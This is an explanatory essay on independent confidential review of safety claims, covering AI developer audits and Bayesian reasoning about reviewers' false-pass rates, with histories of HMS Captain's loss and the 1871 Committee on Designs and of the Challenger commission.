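# Independent confidential review of safety claims about dangerous systems, from naval commissions to AI developers

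## What an independent confidential review is

An independent confidential review is an examination of a hazardous system by outsiders who see evidence that the public cannot see, and who publish only part of it or only their conclusions. Navies and nuclear weapons laboratories have undergone such reviews, as have AI developers since 2025. The organisation that builds a dangerous system usually knows the most about its safety, but it also has the most to gain if the system is judged safe, and its own staff may disagree about whether it is. A review is one way for the public to benefit from the organisation's knowledge without relying only on its word.

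### The parts of a review

Every review starts from a readiness claim, which is an organisation's statement that a hazardous system is safe enough to use, release or develop further. The claim may be a single sentence from an official or a safety case that fills volumes. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers now publish risk reports assessing how dangerous their own models are and whether their safeguards are adequate.

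Accountants have the most settled vocabulary for this kind of review. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, describes three parties to an "assurance engagement". The responsible party runs the operation or provides the information under examination, the practitioner examines it independently, and the users are the people whom the operation affects. The Australian definition, in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), adds that the practitioner aims to gather enough evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". This excludes a consultant who privately tells managers what is wrong with their reactor. The advice may help the managers greatly, but the people who live next to the reactor learn nothing from it.

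*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as a third party's rigorous verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The accountants' definition does not require non-public evidence. According to the paper, audits that fully met its definition did not yet exist as of December 2025, and most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

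A confidential review therefore has five parts: a readiness claim, an outside reviewer, access to secret evidence, a verdict, and readers who cannot check the verdict themselves. The last part makes the review difficult, because readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the reviewer instead. If they could see it, the reviewer would only save them time.

ICAEW cautions that when the responsible party puts a report on its website, strangers may read it without fully understanding its purpose. It says a practitioner should accept the work only if a typical user can be identified. It is not obvious who the typical user of a review of a warhead or an AI model would be, since either might harm almost anyone.

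Reviewers can also be "outside" to different degrees. Either the responsible party or the users may engage the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in both cases, according to ICAEW. Some reviewers visit for a day and read what their hosts give them. At the other extreme, an embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to that of its staff. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and their developers) began doing this at the AI company Anthropic in August 2026.

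### Inspection, outside testing and public inquiry

Routine inspection superficially resembles independent confidential review. The US Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey, which Congress wrote into law in 1882, sends teams aboard ships to check whether the equipment works. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, requires boards of naval officers to examine each vessel at least once every three years if practicable. Since 2020 they have had to do so with minimal notice to the crew, except for ships on trials before joining the fleet. The Board of Inspection and Survey also briefs the defence committees of Congress each year on the ships' condition, measured against established standards.

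These inspections are in some ways stricter than a confidential review, since few invited reviewers can turn up unannounced. But the inspectors are naval officers who report to the Secretary of the Navy, and they apply standards that others have set. They can find that a sprinkler fails, but it is not their job to decide whether the Navy has the wrong idea of a safe ship. Outsiders are often called in because of a dispute over that kind of question.

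Testing a product from outside avoids the problem of secrecy. A laboratory buys a toaster, or a researcher opens an account with an AI service, and tries to make the product fail. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. But the tester can examine only the version available to the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, or sell versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and testing the public product reveals little about either. Published documents do not fill this gap, because they rarely give the exact conditions of a company's own tests or show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

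A public inquiry can obtain that sort of material, and do so in public. Under Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005*, the chairman can take evidence on oath and require people to attend and produce documents. The chairman must also take reasonable steps to let the public and reporters follow the hearings and see the evidence. Reviewers invited by a company have no such powers, and see what their agreement with the company entitles them to.

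Some public inquiries are partly or wholly private, which blurs the line between them and confidential reviews. According to the explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, over a third of the notable inquiries of the previous fifteen years had some restriction on public access. The Bloody Sunday and Hutton inquiries withheld a small amount of highly sensitive material. The Penrose inquiry into the collapse of the insurer Equitable Life was wholly private, and only the panel, the witness and, where appropriate, the witness's lawyers were present. Readers of its findings had to trust the panel much as readers of a confidential review do.

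### Why one organisation gives conflicting testimony

Reviewers who gain access to an organisation usually find conflicting testimony, which means incompatible accounts of the same safety question from its people or documents. Sometimes somebody is lying, but honest people can also contradict each other in at least four ways.

They may have different information. For example, the engineer who ran a test may know that two runs went wrong before the one recorded in the file, while the manager who approved the file doesn't. Secrecy makes this worse, because an organisation that guards its information from outsiders often also limits what each member of its staff can see.

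Independent reviewers may have different incentives from AI developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have to decide when their own systems are too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They also draw on organisational psychology to describe groupthink, in which members of a close team censor their own doubts and explain away warnings together. A witness from such a team may be sincere but wrong, which is a good reason not to treat sincerity as evidence that the system is safe.

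Different definitions of "safe" are the easiest of the four to miss. One person means that the system meets its specification, another that nobody has found a way for it to fail, and a third that the mission justifies the risk. All three can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the system is ready. In older fields, agreed risk thresholds narrow the disagreement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the thresholds that engineers still use to evaluate safety-critical and defence systems to the first risk analyses of the Cold War, such as those for nuclear systems. Governments have not yet agreed on an appropriate risk tolerance for AI. Two employees of an AI company who disagree about readiness may therefore have no common standard to appeal to, and a reviewer who settles the matter has to supply one.

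Finally, summaries lose caveats on the way up. An eighty-page test report becomes a ten-slide briefing, and then a line in a director's notes. Each author cuts what seems secondary, which tends to include the qualifications. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found this at NASA when it examined the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003. Its report, quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, lists among the missing signals "concerns not voiced, information overlooked or dropped from briefings". The board thought managers might have reversed their definitions of the risk without those gaps. Formal procedure did not make up for the loss. In its chapter on organisational causes, the board wrote that managers and engineers in the shuttle programme were overconfident and deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" over the fundamentals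 of safety.

A reviewer has to handle each of the four causes differently. If the witnesses had different information, the reviewer can go back to the original records. If they had different incentives, it helps to interview junior staff without their managers and to protect them afterwards. A disagreement over definitions may end once each witness has to say what result would have changed his mind. If caveats were lost, the reviewer can compare the briefing with the test report it came from. All of this requires access to people and documents as well as to the machine. A reviewer who receives only the final summary will probably not discover that the witnesses disagreed.

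### Legitimate secrecy and its abuse

Why not publish everything and let the experts argue in the open? There are good reasons, and they differ from one field to another.

The first reason for confidentiality is to prevent misuse. A full account of how an AI model's safeguards work would also help people break them, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how somebody might use their models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. National security is a similar reason, since a description of the accident that could set off a warhead reveals something about the warhead. Trade secrets are a less serious concern, but the law protects them too. Private firms can pay to test hull designs at the US Navy's Model Basin, and under the U.S. Code the results are confidential unless the firm consents to their release, though the government may use the data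 for its own purposes. Confidentiality also protects the privacy of customers' data and of witnesses, some of whom would be at risk if their names came out.

The same secrecy can also hide failure. In 2008 six US Navy ships failed their inspections by the Board of Inspection and Survey, and inspectors found critical deficiencies in more than two dozen others. The Navy had usually released such results, but it immediately classified these. Senator Jim Webb asked the Senate Armed Services Committee to look into the decision, and Representative Rob Wittman objected that blanket classification would hinder congressional oversight. Bad safety news is very often both sensitive and embarrassing, as these results were. An enemy would obviously be interested in a list of ships that do not work, which is a respectable reason to classify it, but people outside the Navy could not tell whether it had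 acted for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

It matters who decides what to withhold, and by what test. Under the Inquiries Act, either the minister or the chairman can restrict publication to prevent death or injury, damage to national security or the economy, or the disclosure of commercially sensitive information. They must also weigh how far the restriction would impede "the allaying of public concern". For an invited review, the rules depend on the contract. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts between AI developers and outside assessors as bespoke and rarely visible to the public, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. One result is redaction, in which the organisation reviewed requires the reviewer to remove information from the published report. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted versions for the public,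 provided that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the whole report. This protects the secret information while allowing someone to notice an improper cut, although the company's board is not impartial.

### What a favourable verdict is worth

When reviewers approve a safety claim, a reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much more confident to be. The answer depends heavily on the false-pass rate, which is the share of false safety claims that reviewers approve.

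Let *p* be the reader's confidence in the claim beforehand, *t* the share of true claims that the reviewer passes, and *f* the false-pass rate. After a favourable verdict, the reader's confidence should be

*p* × *t* ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 80% confident in a safety claim and that the reviewer passes 95% of true claims. Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true, and the reviewer passes 760 of them. With a false-pass rate of 20%, the reviewer also passes 40 of the 200 false claims. Of the 800 claims passed, 760 are true, so a pass raises the reader's confidence to 95%. With a false-pass rate of 90%, the reviewer passes 180 false claims, and a pass raises confidence only to 760 ÷ 940, or about 81%.

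| False-pass rate | False claims passed, out of 200 | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 99% | 17% |
| 20% | 40 | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 88% | 29% |
| 90% | 180 | 81% | 67% |

The reader learns almost nothing from a favourable verdict by the lenient reviewer in the bottom row, because this reviewer would probably have given one even if the claim were false. This holds even though the reviewer may be expert, hard-working and right most of the time. If the reviewer passed every true claim instead of 95% of them, the reader's confidence would still reach only 82%. A refusal is also weak evidence, since this reviewer rejects false claims only twice as often as true ones.

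Real readers are worse off than the table implies because they don't know which false-pass rate applies. A reader who thinks 20% and 90% are equally likely should treat the rate as 55%, so a pass should make him about 87% confident in the claim. A company can raise the rate further by choosing among reviewers. Suppose it can consult three, each with a false-pass rate of 20% and each making independent mistakes, and publish any one approval. A false claim then gets through 49% of the time, and a pass should make the reader 89% confident instead of 95%. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditor takes on the company's word.

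A verdict also covers only the claim that the reviewers examined. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors are asked to do less than that. With AI, a verdict that was accurate when issued may mislead within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their systems.

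Outsiders cannot observe a false-pass rate directly, but they can often learn about the circumstances that raise or lower it. Five questions reveal most of these circumstances.

1. Who appointed the reviewers, and could the same people have picked others or sent them home?
2. What did the reviewers see: the original records and the staff who disagreed, or a summary that the organisation had prepared?
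3. What did they test themselves, as opposed to reading about somebody else's tests?
4. What could they publish, who could make them remove things, and could a member who rejected the majority's findings issue a dissenting report?
5. What followed? Did the organisation change or stop anything, and did later events or later investigators bear the verdict out?

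## The loss of HMS Captain and the Admiralty's Committee on Designs, 1870 to 1873

HMS *Captain*, a British ironclad, capsized off Cape Finisterre, Spain, shortly after midnight on 7 September 1870. Nearly 500 men died and 18 survived. Ten other warships came through the same squalls without serious trouble. The Navy's chief designer had argued against her for years, but her officers had complete confidence in her. Two weeks before the loss, the Admiralty, the government department that ran the Navy, had finished calculating how far she could heel before capsizing, but nobody had told her captain. A court-martial investigated the loss in public that autumn. In 1871 the Admiralty appointed a committee of scientists and naval officers to examine its recent designs, including ships that had never been to sea.

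### A ship the designers did not want

Captain Cowper Coles, a naval officer and inventor, wanted to mount a warship's guns in revolving turrets on a hull with low freeboard, which is the height of the deck above the water. Low sides give an enemy less to hit and make the ship a steadier platform for its guns. But the Navy also expected its ocean-going ships to carry a full set of masts and sails, since engines failed and coal ran out. Edward Reed, the Chief Constructor, thought it was dangerous to combine tall masts with low sides. When he designed a turret ship, HMS *Monarch*, he would have accepted sides 12 feet high, but the admirals on the Board of Admiralty chose 14.

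Coles protested that *Monarch* did not represent his ideas. Newspapers and members of Parliament took his side, and the Admiralty let him design a ship with Laird Brothers, shipbuilders at Birkenhead. Evidence at the court-martial later showed that this arrangement had left it unclear who was responsible for the ship's safety. pdavis.nl's *The loss of HMS Captain in 1870* reprints the long reports of that evidence from *The Times*. Reed told the court that when he examined the plans in July 1866 he deliberately took the low freeboard for granted, because it was the point on which he and Coles disagreed. In a second report that August he warned that the ship's stability needed thorough investigation, given her large spread of canvas and probably high centre of gravity. The Lairds replied that they had considered the matter and had "no reason to fear".

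Reed also forbade his staff to use the word "approved" about any detail of the ship. They could say only that they had no objection. His superior, Vice-Admiral Sir Spencer Robinson, the Controller of the Navy, told the Board that he approved neither the design nor the specification. But William Laird assumed that the Admiralty had approved the plans, because otherwise it would not have asked his firm for a price. The designers thought that Coles and the builders had taken on the risk, while the builders thought that the Admiralty shared it.

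HMS Captain was about 800 tons overweight and floated two feet deeper than planned. When she left on her first cruise in May 1870, her freeboard was about 6 feet 4 inches instead of 8 feet.

### Freeboard and the righting lever

A ship's weight acts downwards through her centre of gravity, and the water pushes upwards through the centre of the submerged part of the hull. When the ship is upright, the two forces are in line. When she heels, one side sinks deeper and the upward force shifts towards it, so the two forces tend to turn her upright. The horizontal distance between them is the righting lever. Multiplying the lever by the ship's weight gives the righting moment, which the constructors of 1870 measured in foot-tons. A ship of 1,000 tons with a lever of 2 feet has a righting moment of 2,000 foot-tons.

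At small angles the righting moment is close to

*W* × *m* × sin *θ*

where *W* is the ship's weight, *θ* is the angle of heel and *m* is the metacentric height, a measure of initial stiffness that depends mainly on the ship's breadth and the height of her centre of gravity. *Captain*'s metacentric height was 2.6 feet. Freeboard does not appear in the formula, because it makes no difference while the edge of the deck is above water. Once the edge goes under, further heeling puts much less extra hull into the water. The lever soon reaches its maximum and then shrinks. At the angle of vanishing stability it is zero, and a ship that heels any further will turn over.

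Nathaniel Barnaby, Reed's former assistant, gave the court the stability figures for *Captain*. The edge of her deck went under at 14 degrees of heel, when her righting moment was 5,700 foot-tons. The moment peaked at 7,100 foot-tons at 21 degrees, fell to 5,700 at 31½ degrees and 3,600 at 40 degrees, and vanished at about 54½ degrees. Since she weighed about 7,770 tons, her righting lever was never more than about 11 inches.

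Up to 14 degrees *Monarch*'s stability was much the same. Beyond that the two ships were very different.

| | *Captain* | *Monarch* |
|---|---|---|
| Freeboard as designed | 8 ft | 14 ft |
| Freeboard as completed | about 6 ft 4 in | 14 ft |
| Area of plain sail | about 26,300 sq ft | 27,700 sq ft |
| Heel at 1 p.m. on 6 September 1870 | 9½° | 7° |
| Heel at 3 p.m. on 6 September 1870 | 11° | 6° |
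| Righting moment beyond 14° | at 28°, barely more than at 14° | at 23°, twice as much as at 14° |

*The Times* may have misprinted *Monarch*'s angle as 23 degrees instead of 28, since Barnaby was contrasting the two ships. His point holds at either angle, because *Monarch*'s tall side was still going into the water and pushing her upright harder at angles where *Captain* could gain almost no more righting force.

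In a speech at Liverpool after the loss, Reed explained why this mattered in a squall. A gust strong enough to hold *Monarch* at 30 degrees would first swing her past that angle, perhaps to 35, before her reserve of stability brought her back. The same gust would push *Captain* further over to begin with, and each extra degree would reduce her reserve of stability.

None of this showed in ordinary sailing. In a gale in May 1870 *Captain* heeled to 13 degrees at most, and the admirals who watched her reported that she was steady and behaved well. A voyage on which neither ship heeled much beyond 14 degrees could not show which of them was safe. Nearly every ship with this defect would have passed a test like *Captain*'s cruises. The builders' calculations also failed to reveal the defect. They worked out the righting force at 7 and 10 degrees from the metacentric height, and judged from the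 drawings that stability would go on increasing for some time after the deck went under, but it increased for only seven degrees after that point.

Admiral Sir Alexander Milne, who commanded the fleet, visited HMS Captain on the afternoon before she sank and found the lower edge of her deck level with the sea. Her heel averaged 12½ degrees and sometimes reached 14. Milne told Coles, who was on board as an observer, that he could not reconcile himself to this. Coles answered that there was "not the slightest danger". He died with the crew that night.

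### Who had the figures before she sank

An inclining test finds a ship's centre of gravity. Workers move known weights across the deck in calm water and measure how far the ship heels. Constructors can combine the result with drawings of the hull to calculate the righting lever at every angle, without tilting the ship close to a dangerous angle.

The Lairds asked the Admiralty for such a test on 24 February 1870. The Admiralty replied two days later that it would wait for settled weather and the end of the ship's steam trials. An assistant constructor named Barnes carried out the test at Portsmouth on 29 July. Captain Hugh Burgoyne, who commanded *Captain*, asked how far she had heeled over and, when told 6 degrees, remarked that she would not go beyond that. Barnes told him that another 80 tons of ballast on the upper deck would roughly double the angle. Burgoyne seems to have learned no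 more of the result than this, because he sailed on 4 August and Barnes did not finish his calculations until 22 or 23 August.

The naval architect D. K. Brown, quoted in Naval Gazing (2021), thought it unfair to criticize the calculation for taking three weeks, and noted that the critics had never worked through Barnes's method by hand, as he had. The five months between the Lairds' request and the test are harder to excuse. If the Admiralty had done the test in March, even a slow calculation would have been ready before *Captain*'s first cruise.

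In the two weeks before the ship sank, only the constructors had the stability figures. Reed could not have acted on them, since he had left office on 9 July. Milne had received one admiral's report on the ship and no plans. William Laird first saw her stability curve at the court-martial. Barnaby told the court that, given the reports from officers who had tried her at sea, he and his colleagues had seen nothing in the results to suggest that she might capsize. Barnes wrote in his own report that he did not think she would be unsafe. The constructors expected such a steady ship never to roll anywhere near 54 degrees.

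The central mistake was that the constructors gave more weight to sea trials, which could not detect the defect, than to a calculation that could. Barnaby said he would not have presumed to set his figures against the officers' experience, since nobody could calculate the height of the waves or the force of the wind. He had some reason to be diffident. In 1867 he had used similar calculations to oppose a plan to fit masts and turrets to old warships with their sides cut down, and an eminent naval architect whom the Admiralty consulted had dismissed the calculations.

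Burgoyne did hear warnings, but only in conversation. Reed told him he was glad that Burgoyne, not he, had to go to sea in the Captain. A lieutenant who was an old friend said he considered her unsafe beyond a certain point, and Burgoyne made a joke of it. The master shipwright at Portsmouth mentioned that she seemed "rather crank", meaning that she heeled easily. None of them gave him an angle at which to take in sail, and Burgoyne could dismiss Reed as a known opponent of the ship.

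### What the court-martial decided

Nine naval officers met on board HMS *Duke of Wellington* in Portsmouth Harbour on 27 September. They were formally trying the gunner, James May, and the 17 other survivors, whom nobody seriously blamed. The court was not very independent. Four of its members also gave evidence, and one of them, Captain John Commerell of *Monarch*, had been Burgoyne's friend. But the court sat in public, and newspapers printed witnesses' answers in such detail that Reed wrote in to correct misprints.

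The most important conflict in the testimony was over how much the designers had feared for the ship's safety. Barnaby said that nobody in the department had supposed *Captain* would capsize, and that Reed's objections had never gone that far. Reed said he had resisted proposals for more ships like her because of the danger she was in, and he listed three ways she might have sunk, one of which was exactly what had happened. Yet he also said he had expected her to receive the highest praise at first and to be condemned as unfit for service by the end of her commission, which falls short of predicting that she would capsize within four months.

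Commerell asked Reed why nobody had sent Burgoyne an official warning. Commerell said that if he had seen the stability diagram, he "would not have dared to keep the Captain under sail a single night". Reed answered that a warning from the Admiralty would only have made the ship's supporters carry as much sail as possible to prove it wrong. Reed may have been right about Coles, but Burgoyne never had the chance to show whether he would have listened. Reed's argument would also justify withholding almost any warning from people likely to resent it.

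On 8 October the court acquitted the survivors and found that the pressure of the sails, helped by the heave of the sea, had capsized the ship. A ship with proper stability would have been in no danger under the same sails. The court also recorded that it was convinced the Admiralty had built her "in deference to public opinion" and against the views of the Controller and his department.

The court did not decide between Barnaby and Reed. It regretted that the Admiralty had either failed to tell the Captain's commander what it knew and understood about her stability, or sent her to sea before establishing the facts. This was fair, because the Admiralty was at fault in either case. It also meant the court did not have to say whether the constructors had the right figures and misread them, as Barnaby's evidence suggests.

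Hugh Childers, the First Lord of the Admiralty, who had lost a son in the ship, replied to the court in a published minute. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a speaker complained in August 1871 that the minute blamed some of Childers's colleagues for the loss, and that they first learned of the charge from *The Times*. The speaker also called Childers's rebuke to the court unprecedented. The Admiralty printed the minute with the full proceedings in a 359-page volume, so readers could compare his version with the evidence.

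### The committee of 1871

The Admiralty had more low-sided turret ships under construction. In February 1871, according to Hansard, Sir John Hay asked about seven of them by name, including HMS *Devastation* and her sister ship *Thunderer*. The government replied that the new Committee on Designs had not yet made any recommendation.

Lord Dufferin, a Liberal politician, chaired this committee. Its members included naval officers, the physicist William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), the engineer W. J. Macquorn Rankine, and William Froude, who studied how ships roll and used models to predict their behaviour. The committee's task, according to the title of its report, which the Admiralty published in 1872, was "to examine the designs upon which ships of war have recently been constructed".

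The court-martial had been poorly equipped for that kind of work. Its president had read Barnes a long list of written questions about the theory of naval architecture, and Barnes had answered yes to them. Thomson, Rankine and Froude could check calculations themselves. They had plenty to check, because Barnaby had told the court that, of all the ships listed in its papers, the Admiralty had drawn a full curve of stability only for *Captain*. Froude's model tank at Torquay would have been useful, but it did not open until 1872, after the committee had reported.

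Unlike *Captain*, *Devastation* had no sails and relied on coal. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Devastation (1871) and Thunderer (1872)* describes a drawing of April 1869, signed by Reed, for a turret ship "having a low freeboard and a large coal supply". The wind had much less to push against without sails, so the question was whether waves alone could roll the ship past the angle at which her stability vanished.

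An earlier panel had considered her. A speaker in 1873, reported in Hansard, said that the Admiralty had submitted the design to Coles, the engineer Sir Joseph Whitworth, Lord Lauderdale and one other man, and that they favoured a heavily armoured ship with low freeboard. Coles had spent years campaigning for low freeboard, so his presence makes the panel's support much less informative than it sounds.

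Dufferin's committee had wider access. It took evidence from the Admiralty's constructors and sent questions to naval officers. In February 1871 Hay asked to see the constructors' report to the committee on the cause of *Captain*'s loss. According to Hansard, the Admiralty's spokesman replied that the committee's instructions could be published but that it would be "unusual and inconvenient" to release evidence before the committee had reported.

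The committee signed its report on 26 July 1871, two weeks after *Devastation*'s launch, but the secrecy continued. Hansard records that on 11 August George Goschen, who had succeeded Childers as First Lord, told the Commons that many of the documents were "highly confidential" and that he had not finished reading them. A week later he still would not promise to publish all the evidence. The report reached Parliament only on 19 February 1872, so outsiders had neither the reasoning nor the evidence for nearly seven months.

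They then received the Admiralty's *Evidence, appendix and index to the Report of the Committee*, which runs to 363 pages with 36 plates. Goschen had kept the right to omit material, and people outside the Admiralty could not tell how he had used it, but an expert who distrusted the committee could now dispute the published evidence.

### The verdict on Devastation and the dissent

The committee called *Devastation* "the first-class fighting ship of the immediate future", in a passage quoted in Hansard's record of an 1874 debate. Reed's design was nevertheless changed before she went to sea. By May 1871 the constructors had proposed changes to her and *Thunderer*, and the committee had produced a preliminary report. The main change was an unarmoured structure amidships that raised the sides to the height of the central breastwork, the armoured wall around the bases of the turrets. This gave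 her more side to immerse as she heeled, and gave the crew more room. Her freeboard was then roughly 11 feet amidships, 8½ feet forward and 4 feet aft.

Reed disliked the addition because gunfire could destroy it. *Captain* had raised a similar problem. The first diagram the Admiralty gave the court-martial showed her stability vanishing at 40 degrees instead of 54½, because it left out the light structures at her bow and stern, which an enemy might shoot away. Any claim that *Devastation* was stable therefore depended on whether it referred to the ship before or during a battle. *Fury*, the next in the series, was already in frame when *Captain* sank, and work on her stopped. According to a history reposted by Weapons and Warfare, Barnaby offered the committee several possible changes, and after it reported he redesigned *Fury* with the armoured breastwork extended to her sides. The same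 history describes the light structure on *Devastation* as an unsatisfactory cure.

Two of the naval members, Admirals George Elliot and Alfred Ryder, rejected the majority's report and sent the Admiralty their own on 14 October 1871. Goschen had promised in August to publish any dissents. When the majority's report appeared the following February without theirs, a member of Parliament asked why the two had not been published together. The reply in Hansard was that the dissent was "not a document emanating from the Committee at all", because Elliot and Ryder had not put it to their colleagues for discussion and had submitted it only after the committee's work was over. The Admiralty printed the dissent as a separate paper.

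This objection had some merit. If Elliot and Ryder had circulated their criticisms in July, the majority could have answered them or changed its mind, and the public would have learned which points held up. But printing the dissent separately also meant that readers of the committee's report might not learn that two of its admirals disagreed with it.

Before he joined the committee, Elliot had publicly criticised ships like *Devastation*. He wrote to *The Times* in September 1870 as a close friend of Coles, arguing that *Captain*'s low freeboard was sound and that more beam or less mast would have made her safe. He thought the real danger was turret ships without masts, because they would be helpless if their engines failed near a shore. His dissent is therefore weak evidence that the majority was wrong, since he would probably have disliked *Devastation* whatever the committee found. If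 he had signed the report, his agreement would have been stronger evidence for its conclusions than any other member's.

*Devastation* began her sea trials in January 1873 under Captain William Hewett, and the Admiralty delayed *Thunderer* until it had the results. That March Lord Lauderdale, who had sat on the earlier panel with Coles, told the Lords that no warship had ever combined so low a freeboard with so high a centre of gravity and, according to Hansard, called these "most dangerous features". The trials showed that *Devastation* was a steady gun platform. She joined the Channel squadron in October and later went to the Mediterranean, as pdavis.nl's *HMS Devastation (1871)* records. Even so, the Commons heard in 1874 that the First Lord, with *Captain* in mind, had removed *Devastation* from the list of sea-going ironclads.

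She stayed afloat until the Navy sold her for scrap in 1908. Three decades afloat are much better evidence than the few months at sea that had satisfied *Captain*'s admirers. They support the committee's judgement that the ship was safe, but only with the raised sides, because nobody took Reed's original design to sea.

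## The Challenger commission and NASA's two failure rates, 1986

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA had flown shuttles 24 times before without losing one, and this record reassured its managers much as a few steady cruises had reassured the admirers of HMS *Captain*. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by William Rogers, a former Secretary of State. The commission traced the accident to a leaking joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. It also found that engineers and managers had disagreed about the joint the night before the launch, and that their estimates of the shuttle's overall risk differed by a factor of a thousand.

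### The night before the launch

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. Each joint opened slightly when the booster fired, so the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded some rings and blown past others. The worst case came on the coldest launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986 Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F.

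That evening they held a teleconference with NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The participants' testimony fills much of *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, which became thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the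 decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

The engineers' case had a weakness. Gas had also blown past a ring on a launch at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he could not quantify the effect of cold. He could show only that the damage looked much worse after the cold launch. Normally that would have been enough to justify a delay, because a contractor had to prove that its hardware was ready. Lund told the commission that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he took days to notice the reversal. Nobody could prove that the joint would fail, since it had always held before, and a reviewer who demanded such proof would approve almost any defect that had not yet caused a fatal accident.

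### What the launch officials heard

When Thiokol's managers came back on the line, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had already said all he could, and that nobody had polled him on the final recommendation. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered them an issue that his own level of management was responsible for and had resolved. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told Rogers that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

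Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the history of O-ring damage and that it was recorded in the flight readiness reviews. The Rogers Commission checked several inches of paper from the reviews for the Challenger flight and found no mention of it. Mulloy had also waived a launch constraint on the joint for six flights in a row, and the officials responsible for the launch did not know. The documents were enough to settle whether his testimony was accurate, so no one had to judge whether he was sincere.

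The commission was less sympathetic to Rockwell, the orbiter's contractor, which had worried that ice on the launch pad might hit the vehicle. A Rockwell president testified that the company had judged the launch unsafe, but his two vice presidents at the final meeting had told NASA only that they could not assure its safety. The commission called Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and would not conclude that NASA had overridden a refusal. In both disputes it trusted what people had written or said before the launch over their later accounts of what they had meant or reported.

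The commission went further and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". It had no documents to support this finding about motive. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him, but Lund testified that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. No new flights or tests explained the managers' change of mind.

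### Feynman's slips of paper

Richard Feynman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and a member of the commission, wanted to know whether the same division existed elsewhere in the shuttle programme. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the commission printed as Appendix F of its report, he reported that estimates of the chance per flight of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

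Some of Feynman's best evidence came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges to destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Ullian had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Some of these were new designs with errors that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since each shuttle had two boosters, the risk of a booster failure per flight was double these rates.

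NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets were unmanned, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA's objection had some force because the agency did take more care over crewed flights, but the extra care would have had to prevent 1,999 of every 2,000 failures to lower the failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000.

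Feynman (1987) described in a lecture how he investigated the shuttle's main engines. He asked Marshall to let him talk with a couple of engineers and no managers, but managers came too. He asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a manager, said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer himself. Feynman then asked each person to write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it and described how NASA determined reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he said 100 percent, then 100 percent "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

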